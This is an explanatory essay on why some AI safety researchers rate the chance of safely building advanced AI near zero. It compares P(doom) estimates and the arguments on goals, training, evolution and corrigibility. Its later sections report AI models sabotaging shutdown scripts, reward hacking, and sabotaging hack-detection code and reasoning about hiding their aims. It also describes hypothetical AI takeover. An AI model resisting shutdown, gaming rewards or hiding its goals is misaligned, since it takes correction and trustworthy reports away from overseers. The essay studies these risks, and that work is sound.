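# Why some researchers put the chance of safe advanced AI near zero

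## What is being estimated, and who puts it near zero

AI safety is the study of how to keep AI systems from doing serious harm. Much of the field concerns artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could do the full range of human intellectual work, including scientific research, and superintelligence, which would be far more capable than any human at nearly every intellectual task. Researchers disagree about whether people can build such systems and survive. They often sum up their positions as P(doom), the probability they assign to AI causing human extinction or a comparably permanent catastrophe. The median answer in a 2023 survey of AI researchers was 5 per cent, but a few people say 95 per cent or more.

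Nate Soares has long been near the low end of these estimates. In 2014 the Financial Times reported that Soares, then a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit in Berkeley, saw only a 5 per cent chance of programming sufficient safeguards into advanced AI. This is the newspaper's paraphrase, and it describes a technical achievement rather than human survival as such. The figure also did not come with a belief that the danger was close. In October 2014, replying to a Financial Times story about its work, MIRI cited a survey of leading AI scientists whose median respondent gave AGI a 50 per cent chance by 2050. MIRI counted the equivalent of about five full-time people worldwide doing technical research on making a self-improving AI safe, and it thought the job needed several decades of careful preparation.

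Soares's estimate has changed since then. According to a MIRI colleague, whose account Soares endorsed, it was in double-digit percentages for a while after a conference in Puerto Rico, where the participants' cooperative spirit and understanding of the problem impressed him. He lowered it again when the politics worsened and he decided that some of the key people understood less than he had thought.

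The task is alignment, which means getting an AI system to pursue the goals its makers intend, or at least goals under which people survive. MIRI's 2014 reply gives an example of failure. Programmers tell a powerful system to maximise human happiness, and it works out that the most efficient way to do this, as they have specified it, is to take over the world and put everyone in a padded cell with a heroin drip. The system would know that nobody wanted this, but it would go ahead because its goal is what the programmers wrote down rather than what they meant.

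### The most pessimistic figures

The New York Times reported in *A.I.'s Prophet of Doom Wants to Shut It All Down* (2025) that Eliezer Yudkowsky, who founded MIRI and wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025) with Soares, told a reporter at their first meeting that there was a 99.5 per cent chance AI was going to kill the reporter. Three years earlier, he had announced in a post that MIRI's new strategy was "death with dignity". *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (Kraus, 2025) describes the post as ostensibly an April Fool's joke. In it, Yudkowsky put humanity's chances so low that doubling them would take them from 0 per cent to 0 per cent. He later endorsed a colleague's explanation that he had used zero loosely but was sincerely pessimistic.

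The clearest recent figure for Soares is second-hand. *AI poses 95% risk of human extinction, expert says* (2025), a short news item drawing on The Times of London, reports that he puts the chance of extinction at "at least 95%" if current trends continue. Soares states the condition in his own words, but not the number, in *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (Greenberg, 2025). Asked the title question, he answered that building superhuman AI soon "would be a death sentence" if the builders used anything like modern methods and the present understanding of AI.

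Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who argues that controlling a superintelligence is impossible in principle, goes further. Axios' *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) gives his figure as 99.99 per cent, and other figures attributed to him range from 99.9 to 99.999999 per cent. Connor Leahy, who co-founded the AI research group EleutherAI, and Max Tegmark, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, have both given figures about or above 90 per cent. People usually quote their numbers without defining what is being estimated.

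| Who and when | Figure | Outcome | Condition | Whose words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Soares, 2014 | 5% chance of success | Sufficient safeguards in advanced AI | Someone builds advanced AI (implied) | Financial Times paraphrase |
| Yudkowsky, April 2022 | About 0% chance of survival | Humanity survives | The present course | His own, loosely meant |
| Leahy, November 2024 | 90% or more | "Doom" | Usually quoted without one | Bare number |
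| Tegmark, April 2025 | Over 90% | "Doom" | Usually quoted without one | Bare number |
| Soares, August 2025 | At least 95% | Human extinction | Current trends continue | The Times, second-hand |
| Yudkowsky, reported September 2025 | 99.5% | AI kills the person he is talking to | None stated | Reporter's account in The New York Times |
| Soares, October 2025 | "Death sentence", no number | AI kills everyone | Built soon, with roughly today's methods and understanding | His own, to Greenberg |
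| Yampolskiy, reported September 2026 | 99.99% | "Doom" | None stated | Second-hand, in Axios |

Estimates this close to 100 per cent are easier to compare by the chance of success they leave. Ninety-five per cent leaves one chance in 20, 99.5 leaves one in 200, and 99.99 leaves one in 10,000. The figures attributed to Yampolskiy alone run from one chance in a thousand to one in a hundred million, a factor of 100,000. It is hard to see what evidence could separate the two ends of that range. Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate whose own figure is 10 to 20 per cent, said of people who offer such estimates, "They're just giving you their gut feeling." That seems about right for the decimal places, but it does less to weaken the underlying claim that success would be very surprising.

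Even at MIRI, not all researchers put the chance of safe advanced AI near zero. A colleague of Yudkowsky's surveyed them in about 2021 and got five replies. On one question about bad outcomes from AI, the answers were 66, 70, 70, 96 and 98 per cent. Five replies are too few to represent the institute, but three of the five respondents were far from certain of a bad outcome.

### Why the figures do not line up

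A conditional probability is the probability of one thing on the assumption that another thing is true. Suppose someone thinks there is a 60 per cent chance that anybody builds AGI this century, and a 95 per cent chance of catastrophe if somebody does. Leaving aside catastrophes from lesser AI, the arithmetic is:

- AGI and catastrophe: 0.60 × 0.95 = 57%
- AGI and no catastrophe: 0.60 × 0.05 = 3%
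- no AGI: 40%

Asked for a P(doom), this person could honestly say 57 per cent, the overall chance of catastrophe, or 95 per cent, the chance conditional on AGI being built. A second person who agrees about every technical question, but puts the chance of AGI at 20 per cent because they expect governments to ban it, would give an overall figure of 19 per cent. The middle line is the success probability, the chance that advanced AI is built and no catastrophe follows. It also falls as a ban becomes more likely (to 1 per cent for the second person), even though people survive under a ban. A low success probability is therefore bad news only if advanced AI is also likely to be built, and the conditional figure is the one that reflects technical disagreement.

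Soares's 2025 figure and the book's title are conditional in this way, but Yudkowsky's remark to the reporter is not. Taken literally, a 99.5 per cent chance that AI kills the reporter leaves a combined half a per cent for a worldwide ban, successful alignment, and progress so slow that the reporter dies of old age first. That is a much stronger claim than "if anyone builds it, everyone dies", and it would make campaigning for a ban close to pointless, yet Yudkowsky campaigns for one. He made the remark in conversation, so it probably should not be taken that literally.

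Deadlines make a similar difference. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026) reported that Evan Hubinger, who leads the Alignment Science team at Anthropic, the company that makes the AI system Claude, put the odds of human extinction within the next decade at over 10 per cent. A ten-year estimate has to allow for the possibility that superintelligence takes longer than that to arrive. If, hypothetically, Hubinger gave it a 50 per cent chance of arriving within the decade, his estimate would imply a risk of over 20 per cent if it did arrive, and there would be further risk after the decade. His estimate and Soares's are still far apart, but less so than the figures of 10 and 95 per cent suggest.

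People also mean different things by "doom". Some mean human extinction, some the collapse of civilisation, and some a world in which humans survive but have lost control of their future.

### One person, several numbers

Paul Christiano, who once led alignment work at OpenAI, showed in April 2023 how much the definition can matter. People kept asking him for the probability of a really bad outcome, so he answered several versions of the question. "Powerful AI" here means AI that could make human labour obsolete.

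| Question | Christiano's answer | How it breaks down |
|---|---|---|
| Do AI systems take over? | 22% | 15% for systems that humans build; 7% for smarter systems that those systems build later |
| Do most humans die within ten years of powerful AI? | 20% | 11% because of a takeover; 9% for other reasons, such as more destructive war |
| Has humanity irreversibly messed up its future within those ten years? | 46% | 22% takeover; 9% deaths without a takeover; 15% other routes, such as a permanent dystopia or unwise commitments |

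He asked readers to treat the numbers as having half a significant figure, and said he might answer 50 per cent one day, 66 the next and 33 the day after. Only the 15 per cent estimate had much to do with his job.

Christiano said on a podcast that there was perhaps a 50/50 chance of doom shortly after human-level AI, and a 10 to 20 per cent chance of a takeover that leaves many or most people dead. TechRadar's *Will AI spell doom for humanity?* reported both figures but put only the 50 per cent in its headline.

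Christiano's "50/50" makes him look closer to Yudkowsky than he is. Yudkowsky's 99.5 per cent was the chance that AI kills a given person. Christiano put the chance that most humans die at 20 per cent, and said this was also close to the share of humanity he expected to die, averaged over all outcomes. That share is roughly a given person's chance of dying, so the comparable figures are 99.5 per cent for Yudkowsky and about 20 per cent for Christiano, or about 11 per cent counting only deaths from a takeover. The rest of Christiano's "50/50" consists largely of futures that Yudkowsky would count as survival.

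Christiano's figures also depend on how hard people try to prevent a takeover. The 22 per cent assumes a realistic effort. With no effort, he thought the risk from systems that humans build would be more like 50 per cent than 15. If people never made any effort, he put the chance of an eventual takeover at perhaps 80 to 90 per cent, though he warned that "no effort" is not a fully coherent scenario. That last estimate is not so far from the pessimists' estimates, and much of their disagreement is over how much ordinary precautions would help.

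In September 2026 Christiano, who had just joined OpenAI's board, wrote that if people build superintelligence "without more robust alignment", he expects that "we will permanently lose control of it", and that most people could then die. He gave no number. His warning applies only if superintelligence arrives and alignment does not improve, while his earlier estimate of 22 per cent did not depend on either condition. He may well have become more worried, but comparing the two statements cannot show whether he has.

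### Yudkowsky's bar for success

Yudkowsky is pessimistic even by a low standard of safety. In *AGI Ruin*, a list of his reasons that MIRI publishes on its website, he says he would accept a powerful AGI with a less than 50 per cent chance of killing more than a billion people. "If there are any survivors, you solved alignment," he writes. He rejects stricter standards, such as a mathematical proof of safety or an AI that shares human values in every detail. He thinks nearly all the difficulty lies in getting the risk of everyone dying below near-certainty, and that a team that managed this could probably get the risk under 5 per cent with slightly more effort.

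Yudkowsky asks little of the outcome, only that somebody is left alive, but he counts a system as a success only if it can also do some very large task that stops anyone else from building a dangerous AGI. A sponge is perfectly safe, he says, but building one does not stop another lab from building something lethal six months later. People who reach more hopeful numbers often reject the requirement that the system stop everyone else. Christiano, for example, thought it unclear whether a mix of careful and careless developers would lead to a takeover, since the careful ones could sell their systems to police forces and armies. If that would prevent a takeover, no single decisive act is needed, and much of the difficulty in Yudkowsky's version of the problem disappears.

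### Not impossible, but not on course

Yudkowsky says explicitly that he is not calling alignment impossible. He writes that if we had a textbook from a hundred years in the future, with all the simple ideas that really work, people could probably build an aligned superintelligence in six months. He gives an example from neural networks, the layered calculations behind modern AI. Each unit in a network passes its input through a small function. For decades most researchers used the sigmoid, an S-shaped curve that works badly when a network has many layers. Its replacement, the ReLU, made deep networks much easier to train. The ReLU is the function max(x, 0), which keeps a positive number unchanged and otherwise outputs zero. Researchers took decades to find it, test it and spread it, even though anyone could have written it down in the first years of the field.

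Yudkowsky thinks alignment may have simple solutions that people will not find in time. The first constraint he names is limited time, because computing power and know-how keep spreading and more and more groups become able to build a lethal system. The second is that people have to succeed on the first critical try, the first time anyone runs a system able to kill everyone, because a failure would leave nobody to correct the mistake. He thinks either constraint alone would make the problem extremely hard by historical standards. He would expect people to solve it if they had a century and unlimited retries.

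His near-zero estimate is therefore a forecast about timing, and it ought to change if there were a long halt in AI development or an early discovery of alignment's equivalent of the ReLU. If the missing ideas are that simple, somebody could stumble on one next year. Yampolskiy's estimate doesn't depend on timing, because if control is impossible in principle, another hundred years of research won't make it possible.

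The evidence that people are behind schedule is fairly strong, and not all of it comes from MIRI. In 2014 MIRI asked for several decades of preparation. Twelve years later Hubinger, who works on alignment at Anthropic, one of the leading companies, said that it still has no plan for keeping superintelligence under human control. But he gave his figure of "over 10 per cent" at the same time. He and Soares can agree that there is no plan and still disagree about how likely people are to find one under pressure or to get by without one.

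### Orthogonality and instrumental convergence

Pessimists argue that a badly aligned superintelligence would kill people, rather than just be useless or odd. Their argument starts from two general theses about intelligence and goals.

The orthogonality thesis holds that any level of intelligence can be combined with almost any goal. The standard example is the paperclip maximiser, an AI that uses superhuman skill in chemistry, engineering and persuasion to make as many paperclips as possible. Its intelligence would not lead it to question whether paperclips are worth having. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a blog post on Yudkowsky and Soares's book of the same name, the computer scientist Aaronson calls the thesis one of the crucial underpinnings of their case. He also announced a public debate with Soares about it. If the thesis is right, a sufficiently intelligent machine would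 not automatically be kind. But the thesis shows only that a mind with a terrible goal is possible, not that engineers are likely to produce one.

The second thesis, instrumental convergence, holds that most goals give an agent reason to gain power and avoid shutdown. MIRI's example from 2014 is an AGI with the goal of maximising the share price of the oil company Shell. The agent could push the price higher if it controlled the world, and people who might switch it off are a threat to the price. Taking over the world and removing those people would therefore serve the goal, even though the goal includes nothing about people or governments. The same plan would serve nearly any other goal.

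An off switch may not help, because a superintelligent agent could foresee an attempt to switch it off and take precautions. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who wrote *Superintelligence* (2014), makes this point in Oxford Martin School's *Nick Bostrom on artificial intelligence*. He asks whether the other great apes would stand a much better chance against humans if every human had an off switch on the back of the neck. Researchers call the missing property corrigibility, which means accepting correction or shutdown without resisting. MIRI listed it as an unsolved technical problem in 2014.

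Instrumental convergence is a claim about agents that pursue a goal hard and care about little else. Yudkowsky reasons that people are made of atoms a paperclip maximiser could use, so leaving them alive would mean fewer paperclips. Christiano is less sure that a takeover would kill most people. He put the chance of takeover at 22 per cent and the chance of mass death from takeover at 11, so most people live in about half of his takeovers. His main reason was that AI systems might care about humans a small amount, perhaps through something like common-sense morality or because training leaves them with messy, mixed values. That might be enough, because a system that had taken over could keep people alive while giving up little. Whether a system would care even that much depends on its training, which neither thesis covers.

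The two theses also do not yield a probability, even together. They make it plausible that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would be deadly. An estimate of 95 per cent also requires the claim that developers using anything like present methods will almost certainly give it the wrong goals.

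## Why training is expected to produce the wrong goals

Yudkowsky argues for that claim in points 10 to 24 of *AGI Ruin* (2022). His argument depends on how developers make modern AI systems, which is quite unlike ordinary programming.

Developers start with a neural network whose parameters, the billions of numbers that determine what it does, are set to random values. They feed in some text, score the network's output with a formula called a loss function, and calculate how a small change to each parameter would affect the score. Then they adjust every parameter slightly in the direction that improves the score. This is called gradient descent, and a large training run repeats it over trillions of words. The network first learns to predict human writing. Developers then reward answers that human raters like or that pass an automatic check, such as whether a program runs.

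### From good behaviour to wrong goals

Training scores a network only on its output. If the network has goals, they are patterns in its parameters, and gradient descent changes them only to the extent that they affect that output. Yudkowsky says nobody has a general way to put a particular inner property into a system or check that it is there. He thinks this would be a problem even if the scoring were perfect, because rewarding a system for something does not give it a lasting aim to pursue that thing in new circumstances.

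Raters also make regular, predictable mistakes, so a system that learned their judgements exactly would learn the mistakes too. It could also get high ratings without doing well, by fooling the raters or taking control of the rating process. Yudkowsky therefore expects disaster whether or not the system learns to care about its ratings. A superintelligence that wanted high ratings would have a reason to get rid of people who might lower them, and one that wanted something else would have the usual instrumental reasons to take power. MIRI's *The basic reasons I expect AGI ruin* (2023) adds that some lessons have no safe training examples. Developers can't collect real cases of a system killing people and give them low ratings, so they have to use substitutes.

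Many different goals can produce the same good behaviour. Yudkowsky and Soares illustrate this with an AI trained to paint a barn red, on a question-and-answer page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The AI might end up liking smooth arm movements, approving looks or bright colours, and would most likely have a jumble of such preferences. Any of these would get the barn painted, so the developers would give the same reward. A system that only pretends to share its developers' goals would also paint the barn.

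This alone doesn't prove much. Many odd rules would fit the photographs used to train a network to recognise cats but fail on new ones, yet such networks usually do well on new photographs. Pessimists need a reason to think that goals will carry over to new situations less reliably than cat recognition does.

Part of their reason is distribution shift, a difference between the situations in which developers trained a system and those it later meets. With most software, engineers can fix the resulting problems as they appear. Yudkowsky argues that with AGI the shift is large and unavoidable. Developers cannot let a system try to kill its operators and then correct it, so they must train it while it is too weak to be a threat. Its good behaviour must then carry over to when it is strong enough to be one. Developers also cannot train a system by having it repeat the very large task that Yudkowsky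 wants an aligned system to perform, so its good behaviour must carry over to that task too.

Yudkowsky also expects some problems to stay hidden until late, such as a system deliberately appearing more aligned than it is. Knowing nothing else, he says, we might guess that this problem arises about midway through the sequence of problems superintelligence poses, so about half of them will first appear after it. Nobody has counted the problems, so this is only a guess. Researchers can try to make the later problems appear earlier by deliberately creating them in a laboratory. Yudkowsky grants that this could help if researchers foresee the right problems, reproduce them faithfully, and find solutions that still work on the real ones, but he thinks that "sounds possibly kinda hard".

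His most difficult example is a successful takeover, which an AI considers for real only when it expects to win. Researchers can stage a toy version and train the bad behaviour away, but he expects these fixes to be narrow and to fail once the system is thinking very differently. By then, the people in charge would also lack relevant experience, because all their habits come from working with systems that could not hurt them.

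The other reason is that training corrects false beliefs but not wrong goals that produce the right behaviour. A network with false beliefs about chemistry will make bad predictions about chemistry, which lower its score, and gradient descent will fix the beliefs. If a network has a goal its developers did not intend, but the goal leads to the right behaviour in every training situation, the network gets a perfect score and the goal is not corrected. There is also roughly one correct description of the world, but there are endless consistent sets of goals. Yudkowsky adds that general reasoning has a fairly simple core, which is why brains that evolved with no need for astronomy could get people to the Moon. He thinks alignment has no such core for training to find. He concludes that once abilities start to carry over to new situations, they carry over further than alignment does.

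He also expects the abilities to arrive quickly, causing many safeguards to fail at about the same time. That matters a great deal if people have to get alignment right on the first critical try.

The weakest part of this argument is probably the claim that alignment has no simple core. A capable system has to understand people well to predict what they write, so it will have an accurate idea of what its developers want. Yudkowsky does not dispute this, but he would say that knowing what somebody wants is different from caring about it. But if the network already contains that idea, it may be easier for training to attach the system's motives to it than to build a strange substitute. Whether this happens depends on which solutions gradient descent tends to find, and the argument so far does not establish that.

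### Squirrels, sugar and flattery

Chapter 4 of the 2025 book restates the argument with far more biology. *Resources for Chapter 4*, in the supplement, gives the chapter's title as "You Don't Get What You Train For". *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, also in the supplement, begins with squirrels and expands on the chapter.

A squirrel hoards nuts because it has an urge to, not because it plans to survive the winter and breed in the spring. Such a plan would take a brain with concepts like "winter" and "mating", and the ancestors of squirrels had to get through winters long before they could have had one. The urge was simple and it worked, so it spread. Human taste has a similar history. Linking pleasure to sweetness was easier than linking it to nutrition, and for most of human history sweetness and nutrition went together. Then, as Soares put it on the Clearer Thinking podcast, people invented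 Oreos and Doritos, and a small difference between what they wanted and what was good for them became large.

Yudkowsky and Soares think gradient descent works in much the same way, keeping whatever mechanism most readily improves the score. Their example from current AI is flattery. Developers want chatbots to do what is good for users, but the training data do not clearly separate that from doing what makes users say the chatbot was helpful. Yudkowsky and Soares believe chatbots have acquired something like a basic urge to flatter, which is mostly harmless but goes badly wrong with a user who is close to psychosis.

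The restatement is easier to follow than the 2022 list and slightly different. Much of *AGI Ruin* concerns the emergence of a powerful inner reasoner with its own objective. The later version starts with a mess of shallow urges and considers what they would add up to in a much smarter system with more control over its surroundings. It acknowledges that this may not happen exactly as described, and that the squirrel is only one example of how things could get complicated. Starting from shallow urges makes the argument harder to refute by showing that present models have no coherent goals. It also makes it harder to predict what the urges would turn into, as the later version admits, but it claims that the result will very probably leave no room for people.

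### The analogy with evolution

Both versions rely on the one case in which a simple optimising process has produced general intelligence. For millions of years natural selection favoured traits that left more surviving copies of an organism's genes, a measure biologists call inclusive genetic fitness. Yet the humans it produced want food, sex, friendship and status, and they invented contraception. Sperm and egg banks would let people have hundreds of offspring, but few people use them that way.

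The supplement describes an online poll in which a "shady superbeing" offers, for a dollar, to put one of your chromosomes into each of a million children, the genetic equivalent of having about 21,739 children. Of more than 1,500 respondents, 48.9 per cent said no, and at $10,000 only 30 per cent said yes. Yudkowsky and Soares warn readers not to take the poll very seriously, since most respondents were probably Yudkowsky's followers.

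*AGI Ruin* also stresses the timing. Humans turned away from reproduction only thousands of years after they began farming, in a short burst of technology and reflection just before they became powerful enough for the change to matter. If AI follows the same pattern, decades of good behaviour beforehand would be weak evidence of how it would act once powerful.

Quintin Pope, an AI researcher, argues in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (2023) that people should drop the evolution analogy. ("Sharp left turn" is the pessimists' name for a sudden jump in abilities that alignment doesn't keep up with.) An animal learns throughout its life, but nearly all of that learning is lost when it dies. Its genes are passed on, but they change very slowly. Pope supposes that a brain makes two small updates a second, or about 1.2 billion in a 20-year generation, while natural selection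 takes one step. Once humans developed culture, they could pass on some of what they learned. If even one part in 10,000 got through, culture would accumulate information about 100,000 times as fast as evolution did.

On this account, humans took off because culture began to preserve some of what brains learned, almost all of which had previously been lost. AI developers have no comparable loss to fix, because they already put most of their computing power into training one large network directly. To repeat what happened in evolution, Pope says, a developer would have to build a learning system inside the learning system, give the inner one no objective that mentions what the developer wants, give it billions of times more optimisation than the outer one, and leave it unsupervised. He compares this to a car company that uses landmines as hubcaps, because other car makers can learn little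 from its explosions.

Pope similarly argues that modern humans' use of contraception is poor evidence about what one trained system will do when its surroundings change. Brains learn from rewards and errors throughout life, and modern people did not grow up on the savannah. Ancient and modern humans are therefore closer to two separate training runs of the same design on different data than to one system trained on the savannah and then released into the modern world. In *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Pope also pointed out that ancestral humans had no concept of inclusive genetic fitness, so selection could not have attached their desires to it, whereas a language model has read a great deal about what people want.

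Pope made the positive case with Nora Belrose, another AI researcher, in their 2023 essay *AI is easy to control*. Steven Byrnes, who is much more pessimistic, reports in *Thoughts on "AI is easy to control" by Pope & Belrose* that they put the chance of AI causing human extinction at about 1 per cent. Pope and Belrose's main reason is that AIs are "white boxes". Developers can read and adjust every parameter, and gradient descent uses that access to push the whole network towards the behaviour they want, whereas natural selection could alter a brain only indirectly, through genes. In a comment on Byrnes's post, Belrose said she thought the argument would hold not just for today's language models but for nearly any AI that developers align with white-box optimisation rather than, say, rewards and punishments.

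### What the pessimists say in reply

In *Quick takes on "AI is easy to control"*, Soares answered that there is a huge gap between having a network's parameters and understanding them. He agreed that researchers could probably work out what is happening inside AIs eventually, but he thought the research was too slow and worried about the order in which things would happen. Pope replied under the same post that Soares had misunderstood his point, which was that gradient descent controls a system better than methods without access to the parameters, even if the person using it has no idea how the system works.

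Pope is right that these are separate questions. An optimiser can improve a network's score without understanding the network. But the score measures behaviour, so if two sets of goals lead to the same behaviour throughout training, access to every parameter doesn't help the optimiser select the right one. Direct access helps get the behaviour right, but it helps much less with the ambiguity in the barn-painting example.

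*Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species*, another part of the book's supplement, goes further and argues that gradient descent makes the problem worse because it adjusts every parameter directly. Natural selection had to fit the design of a whole brain into a genome of about 750 megabytes, and the paper argues that this limit helped make humans honest. Our ancestors benefited from seeming to be good friends, but the genome had no room for a complete guide to when lying is safe, so the easiest way to build a creature that seemed friendly was often to build one that was. Gradient descent has room for an enormous number of conversational habits, so it can produce friendly talk without friendliness behind it.

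*Human Values Are Contingent* gives a similar account of kindness. Early humans needed to predict each other, and the best model they had of another person's brain was their own. That may be why people wince when they see someone else drop a rock on their toe. An AI did not learn about people by using a similar brain as a model, so it has no particular reason to react that way.

The reply is clever, but it also weakens the argument from evolution. If gradient descent differs so much from natural selection that we shouldn't expect it to reproduce human kindness, we should also be less sure that it will reproduce the human indifference to genetic fitness. The authors also warn against general biological analogies. They can still use evolution to show that this kind of failure is possible, but not to estimate how often it would happen in a process they agree is very different. An estimate near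 95 per cent depends on that frequency.

Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer on AI, defended a more modest use of the evolution analogy in *Response to Quintin Pope's Evolution Provides No Evidence*. He argued that if we ignored every past case whose mechanism we understand and which doesn't apply directly to AI, we would have to throw out nearly all historical comparisons. This seems fair, since Pope gives good reasons for treating evolution as weak evidence but not for disregarding it.

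Yudkowsky predicted in *AGI Ruin* that people would cite technical differences such as gradient descent's wider "information bottleneck", and complained that they would be setting aside the only known case of general intelligence in favour of cases that don't include it. But a single case can't show which of its features mattered. Selective breeding also shapes animals from outside, and its results look rather different. Christiano suggested in 2022 that if the most careful and friendly humans had been breeding other humans for friendliness all along, the results would probably have stayed friendly up to a level far beyond present human abilities. *Selective breeding as a better analogy for gradient descent*, a response to the book, makes the same comparison. A breeder chooses what to select for and can watch for trouble, as an AI developer can and natural selection could not, although nobody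 has bred an animal smarter than the breeder.

The optimists' case also has a gap. Pope listed eight alignment techniques and eleven recent advances in AI capabilities, and expected no catastrophic interference in any of the 88 combinations. He did not test them, though he urged others to. Most of the eleven advances are changes such as a more efficient way to store numbers or a better setting for the size of a training run. Alignment methods might well survive those changes and still fail in a system that could outwit its developers. Pope also thought a fast take-off was possible, through AIs either doing AI research or gathering their own training data. He considered the second route riskier, because feedback loops could carry an AI away from human values, but still manageable.

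The two sides also disagree about what a network gets from training on so much human writing. Yudkowsky and Soares say that a system can predict what drunk people will say without being drunk. Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who writes about AI risk, asks in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* how much it would matter if AI motives were alien. He takes the worry about strange drives seriously but is less troubled by it than Yudkowsky and Soares are, especially for AIs of intermediate ability, which he hopes could help with safety research. If he is right, developers could get a lot of help from systems whose motives are odd but good enough, before anyone has to align a superintelligence.

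### The shutdown problem

If developers can't be sure of getting the goals right, they could try to build a system that lets them fix mistakes, a property called corrigibility. *AGI Ruin* describes this as one of only two basic approaches. The other is to build a system that wants exactly what people would want if they knew more and thought for longer, and then let it act without further supervision. Yudkowsky considers that far too complicated to teach on a first attempt. He finds corrigibility more promising, but "still lethally unworkable".

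The difficulty is again instrumental convergence. Yudkowsky writes, "You can't bring the coffee if you're dead," and the same is true of nearly every other task. Corrigibility, which includes accepting correction and shutdown, is therefore an exception to the reasoning that makes a system good at achieving goals. He compares training for it to teaching a system that 222 + 222 = 555 after it has learned how addition works. The system might learn to give that answer on the training problems, but he would expect the lesson to fail on very different problems, because it contradicts everything else the system knows about addition.

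MIRI tried to solve a small, precise version of the problem, set out in *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein, Yudkowsky and colleagues, 2015). An agent chooses the action with the highest expected utility, where utility is a number that measures how well things go by the agent's own goals. The agent has a normal goal and a second goal of shutting down safely, and a button switches it from one to the other. The task is to write a single utility formula that makes the agent work normally until someone presses the button and then shut down, without trying to influence whether anyone presses it. The agent should also keep the button working and make sure any other AI it builds obeys the button too.

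It is hard to design an agent that neither resists shutdown nor seeks it. Suppose an agent expects 10 units of utility if it keeps working and 1 unit if someone presses a button to shut it down. If the chance of a press is p, its expected utility is 10(1 − p) + 1p, or 10 − 9p. The agent does best by making p as small as possible, so it will hide the button or talk people out of using it. Raising the utility of shutdown to 20 makes the expected utility 10 + 10p. The agent then does best by making p as large as possible, so it may misbehave to frighten someone into pressing the button.

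Stuart Armstrong, one of the paper's authors, had proposed a way to balance the two. His formula adds a correction to the shutdown branch, equal to what the agent expects if nobody presses the button minus what it expects if somebody does. In the first example the correction is 10 − 1 = 9. Both branches are then worth 10, p disappears from the calculation, and the agent gains nothing by causing or preventing a press.

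But an agent that doesn't care about the button has no reason to look after it:

- Suppose the agent could use the button's wiring as spare parts, and so do its normal job very slightly better. Leaving the button alone is worth 10, and dismantling it is worth 10.01. The agent dismantles it.
- Suppose instead that luck decides how the normal job goes, with equal chances of 14 and 6, for an average of 10. The agent could arrange for someone to press the button whenever the luck is bad. The cases without a press are then all worth 14, the correction lifts the other cases to 14 as well, and the agent's expected utility rises from 10 to 14 although nothing has improved.

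Decision theorists call the second trick "managing the news". One repair is to have the agent choose its actions as though nobody will ever press the button. The agent then gains nothing by rigging the button, but it has even less reason to keep the button working or to build it into a successor. The 2015 paper reported that no proposal met all the requirements and left the problem open. In *AGI Ruin*, Yudkowsky says that MIRI tried and failed to solve it.

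The failure is some evidence that the problem is hard, because the researchers were working on a much simplified version. They could write any utility function they liked, which nobody can do with a neural network, and they still could not get the behaviour they wanted. But a handful of people failing to find a formula does not show that none exists. The result also concerns agents that maximise expected utility with perfect consistency. Many people let others overrule them out of habit or principle, without a formula for it, and training might give an AI the same kind of habit. Yudkowsky replies with the arithmetic example. He expects such a habit to break down in a system that reasons well enough to notice how much the habit hinders its goals.

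Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies dangerous AI behaviour, tested existing models for this problem in 2025. It gave them a series of simple maths problems and warned that the computer would shut down partway through. OpenAI's o3 model sabotaged the shutdown script in 7 of 100 runs, despite instructions to allow the shutdown. This looks a lot like the coffee argument, since a model that shuts down can't finish its problems. Senthooran Rajamanoharan and Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind suspected that the models were confused about which instruction took priority. When they stated clearly that the shutdown did, the models they tested stopped resisting. Palisade later reported that several newer models, including Grok 4 and GPT-5, sometimes interfered even when explicitly instructed not to. The disagreement is about whether these models were protecting themselves or were just too focused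 on finishing the task. The answer may not matter much for the pessimists' argument, because instrumental convergence doesn't require a model to fear death.

### Experiments on what training instils

The argument that training will produce the wrong goals was almost entirely theoretical in 2022. Researchers have since begun to test parts of it, and some of the results raise problems for both its supporters and its critics.

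Betley, Tan, Warncke and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, further trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 programming exercises in which the assistant supplied code with a security hole and did not mention it. They then asked the model unrelated questions. On eight questions they had selected, it gave malicious or otherwise misaligned answers about 20 per cent of the time, including the opinion that AIs should enslave humans. The original GPT-4o gave essentially none. In a control experiment, the code was just as insecure, but the user had asked for it for a legitimate purpose such as a computer security class, and the model did not turn malicious. The misalignment therefore apparently came from what the code implied about the assistant's intentions, rather than from the code itself.

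A pessimist can point out that the researchers trained for one narrow habit and got a change of character nobody had asked for. Yet Yudkowsky's first reaction was hopeful. He wrote on X that he would not have predicted the result and that it was possibly the best AI news of the year so far. It suggested to him that good things were becoming linked inside the model, so that even writing secure code went along with being kind. If so, alignment may have something like the simple core that *AGI Ruin* denies, at least in present models. Developers could then hope that training a system to be good in some ways would make it better in others.

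Wang, Dupré la Tour, Watkins and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) found similar evidence in *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*. They looked inside models that had gone wrong like this and found a pattern of activity that is also strong when a model processes the words of morally dubious characters. Turning the pattern up or down made the model more or less misaligned, and further training on a few hundred harmless examples was enough to restore good behaviour. These models seem to have adopted a familiar human role, the villain. This is some evidence against the view that AI motives will be utterly alien, and for Pope's belief that training on human writing matters.

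*Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Production RL* (MacDiarmid, Wright, Uesato and colleagues at Anthropic, 2025) describes an experiment closer to ordinary AI development. It examines the side effects of reward hacking, which means getting a high score by cheating, for example by making a program report that it has passed its tests when it has not. The researchers gave a model documents describing some ways to cheat, then trained it on real coding tasks from Anthropic's training programme, chosen because they were open to cheating. The model learned to cheat, as expected, but it also began to reason about harmful goals and cooperate with malicious users. When asked to help with code for detecting reward hacking, it tried to sabotage the work about 12 per cent of the time. When asked a simple question about its goals, it reasoned about hiding its true aims in around half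 of its answers.

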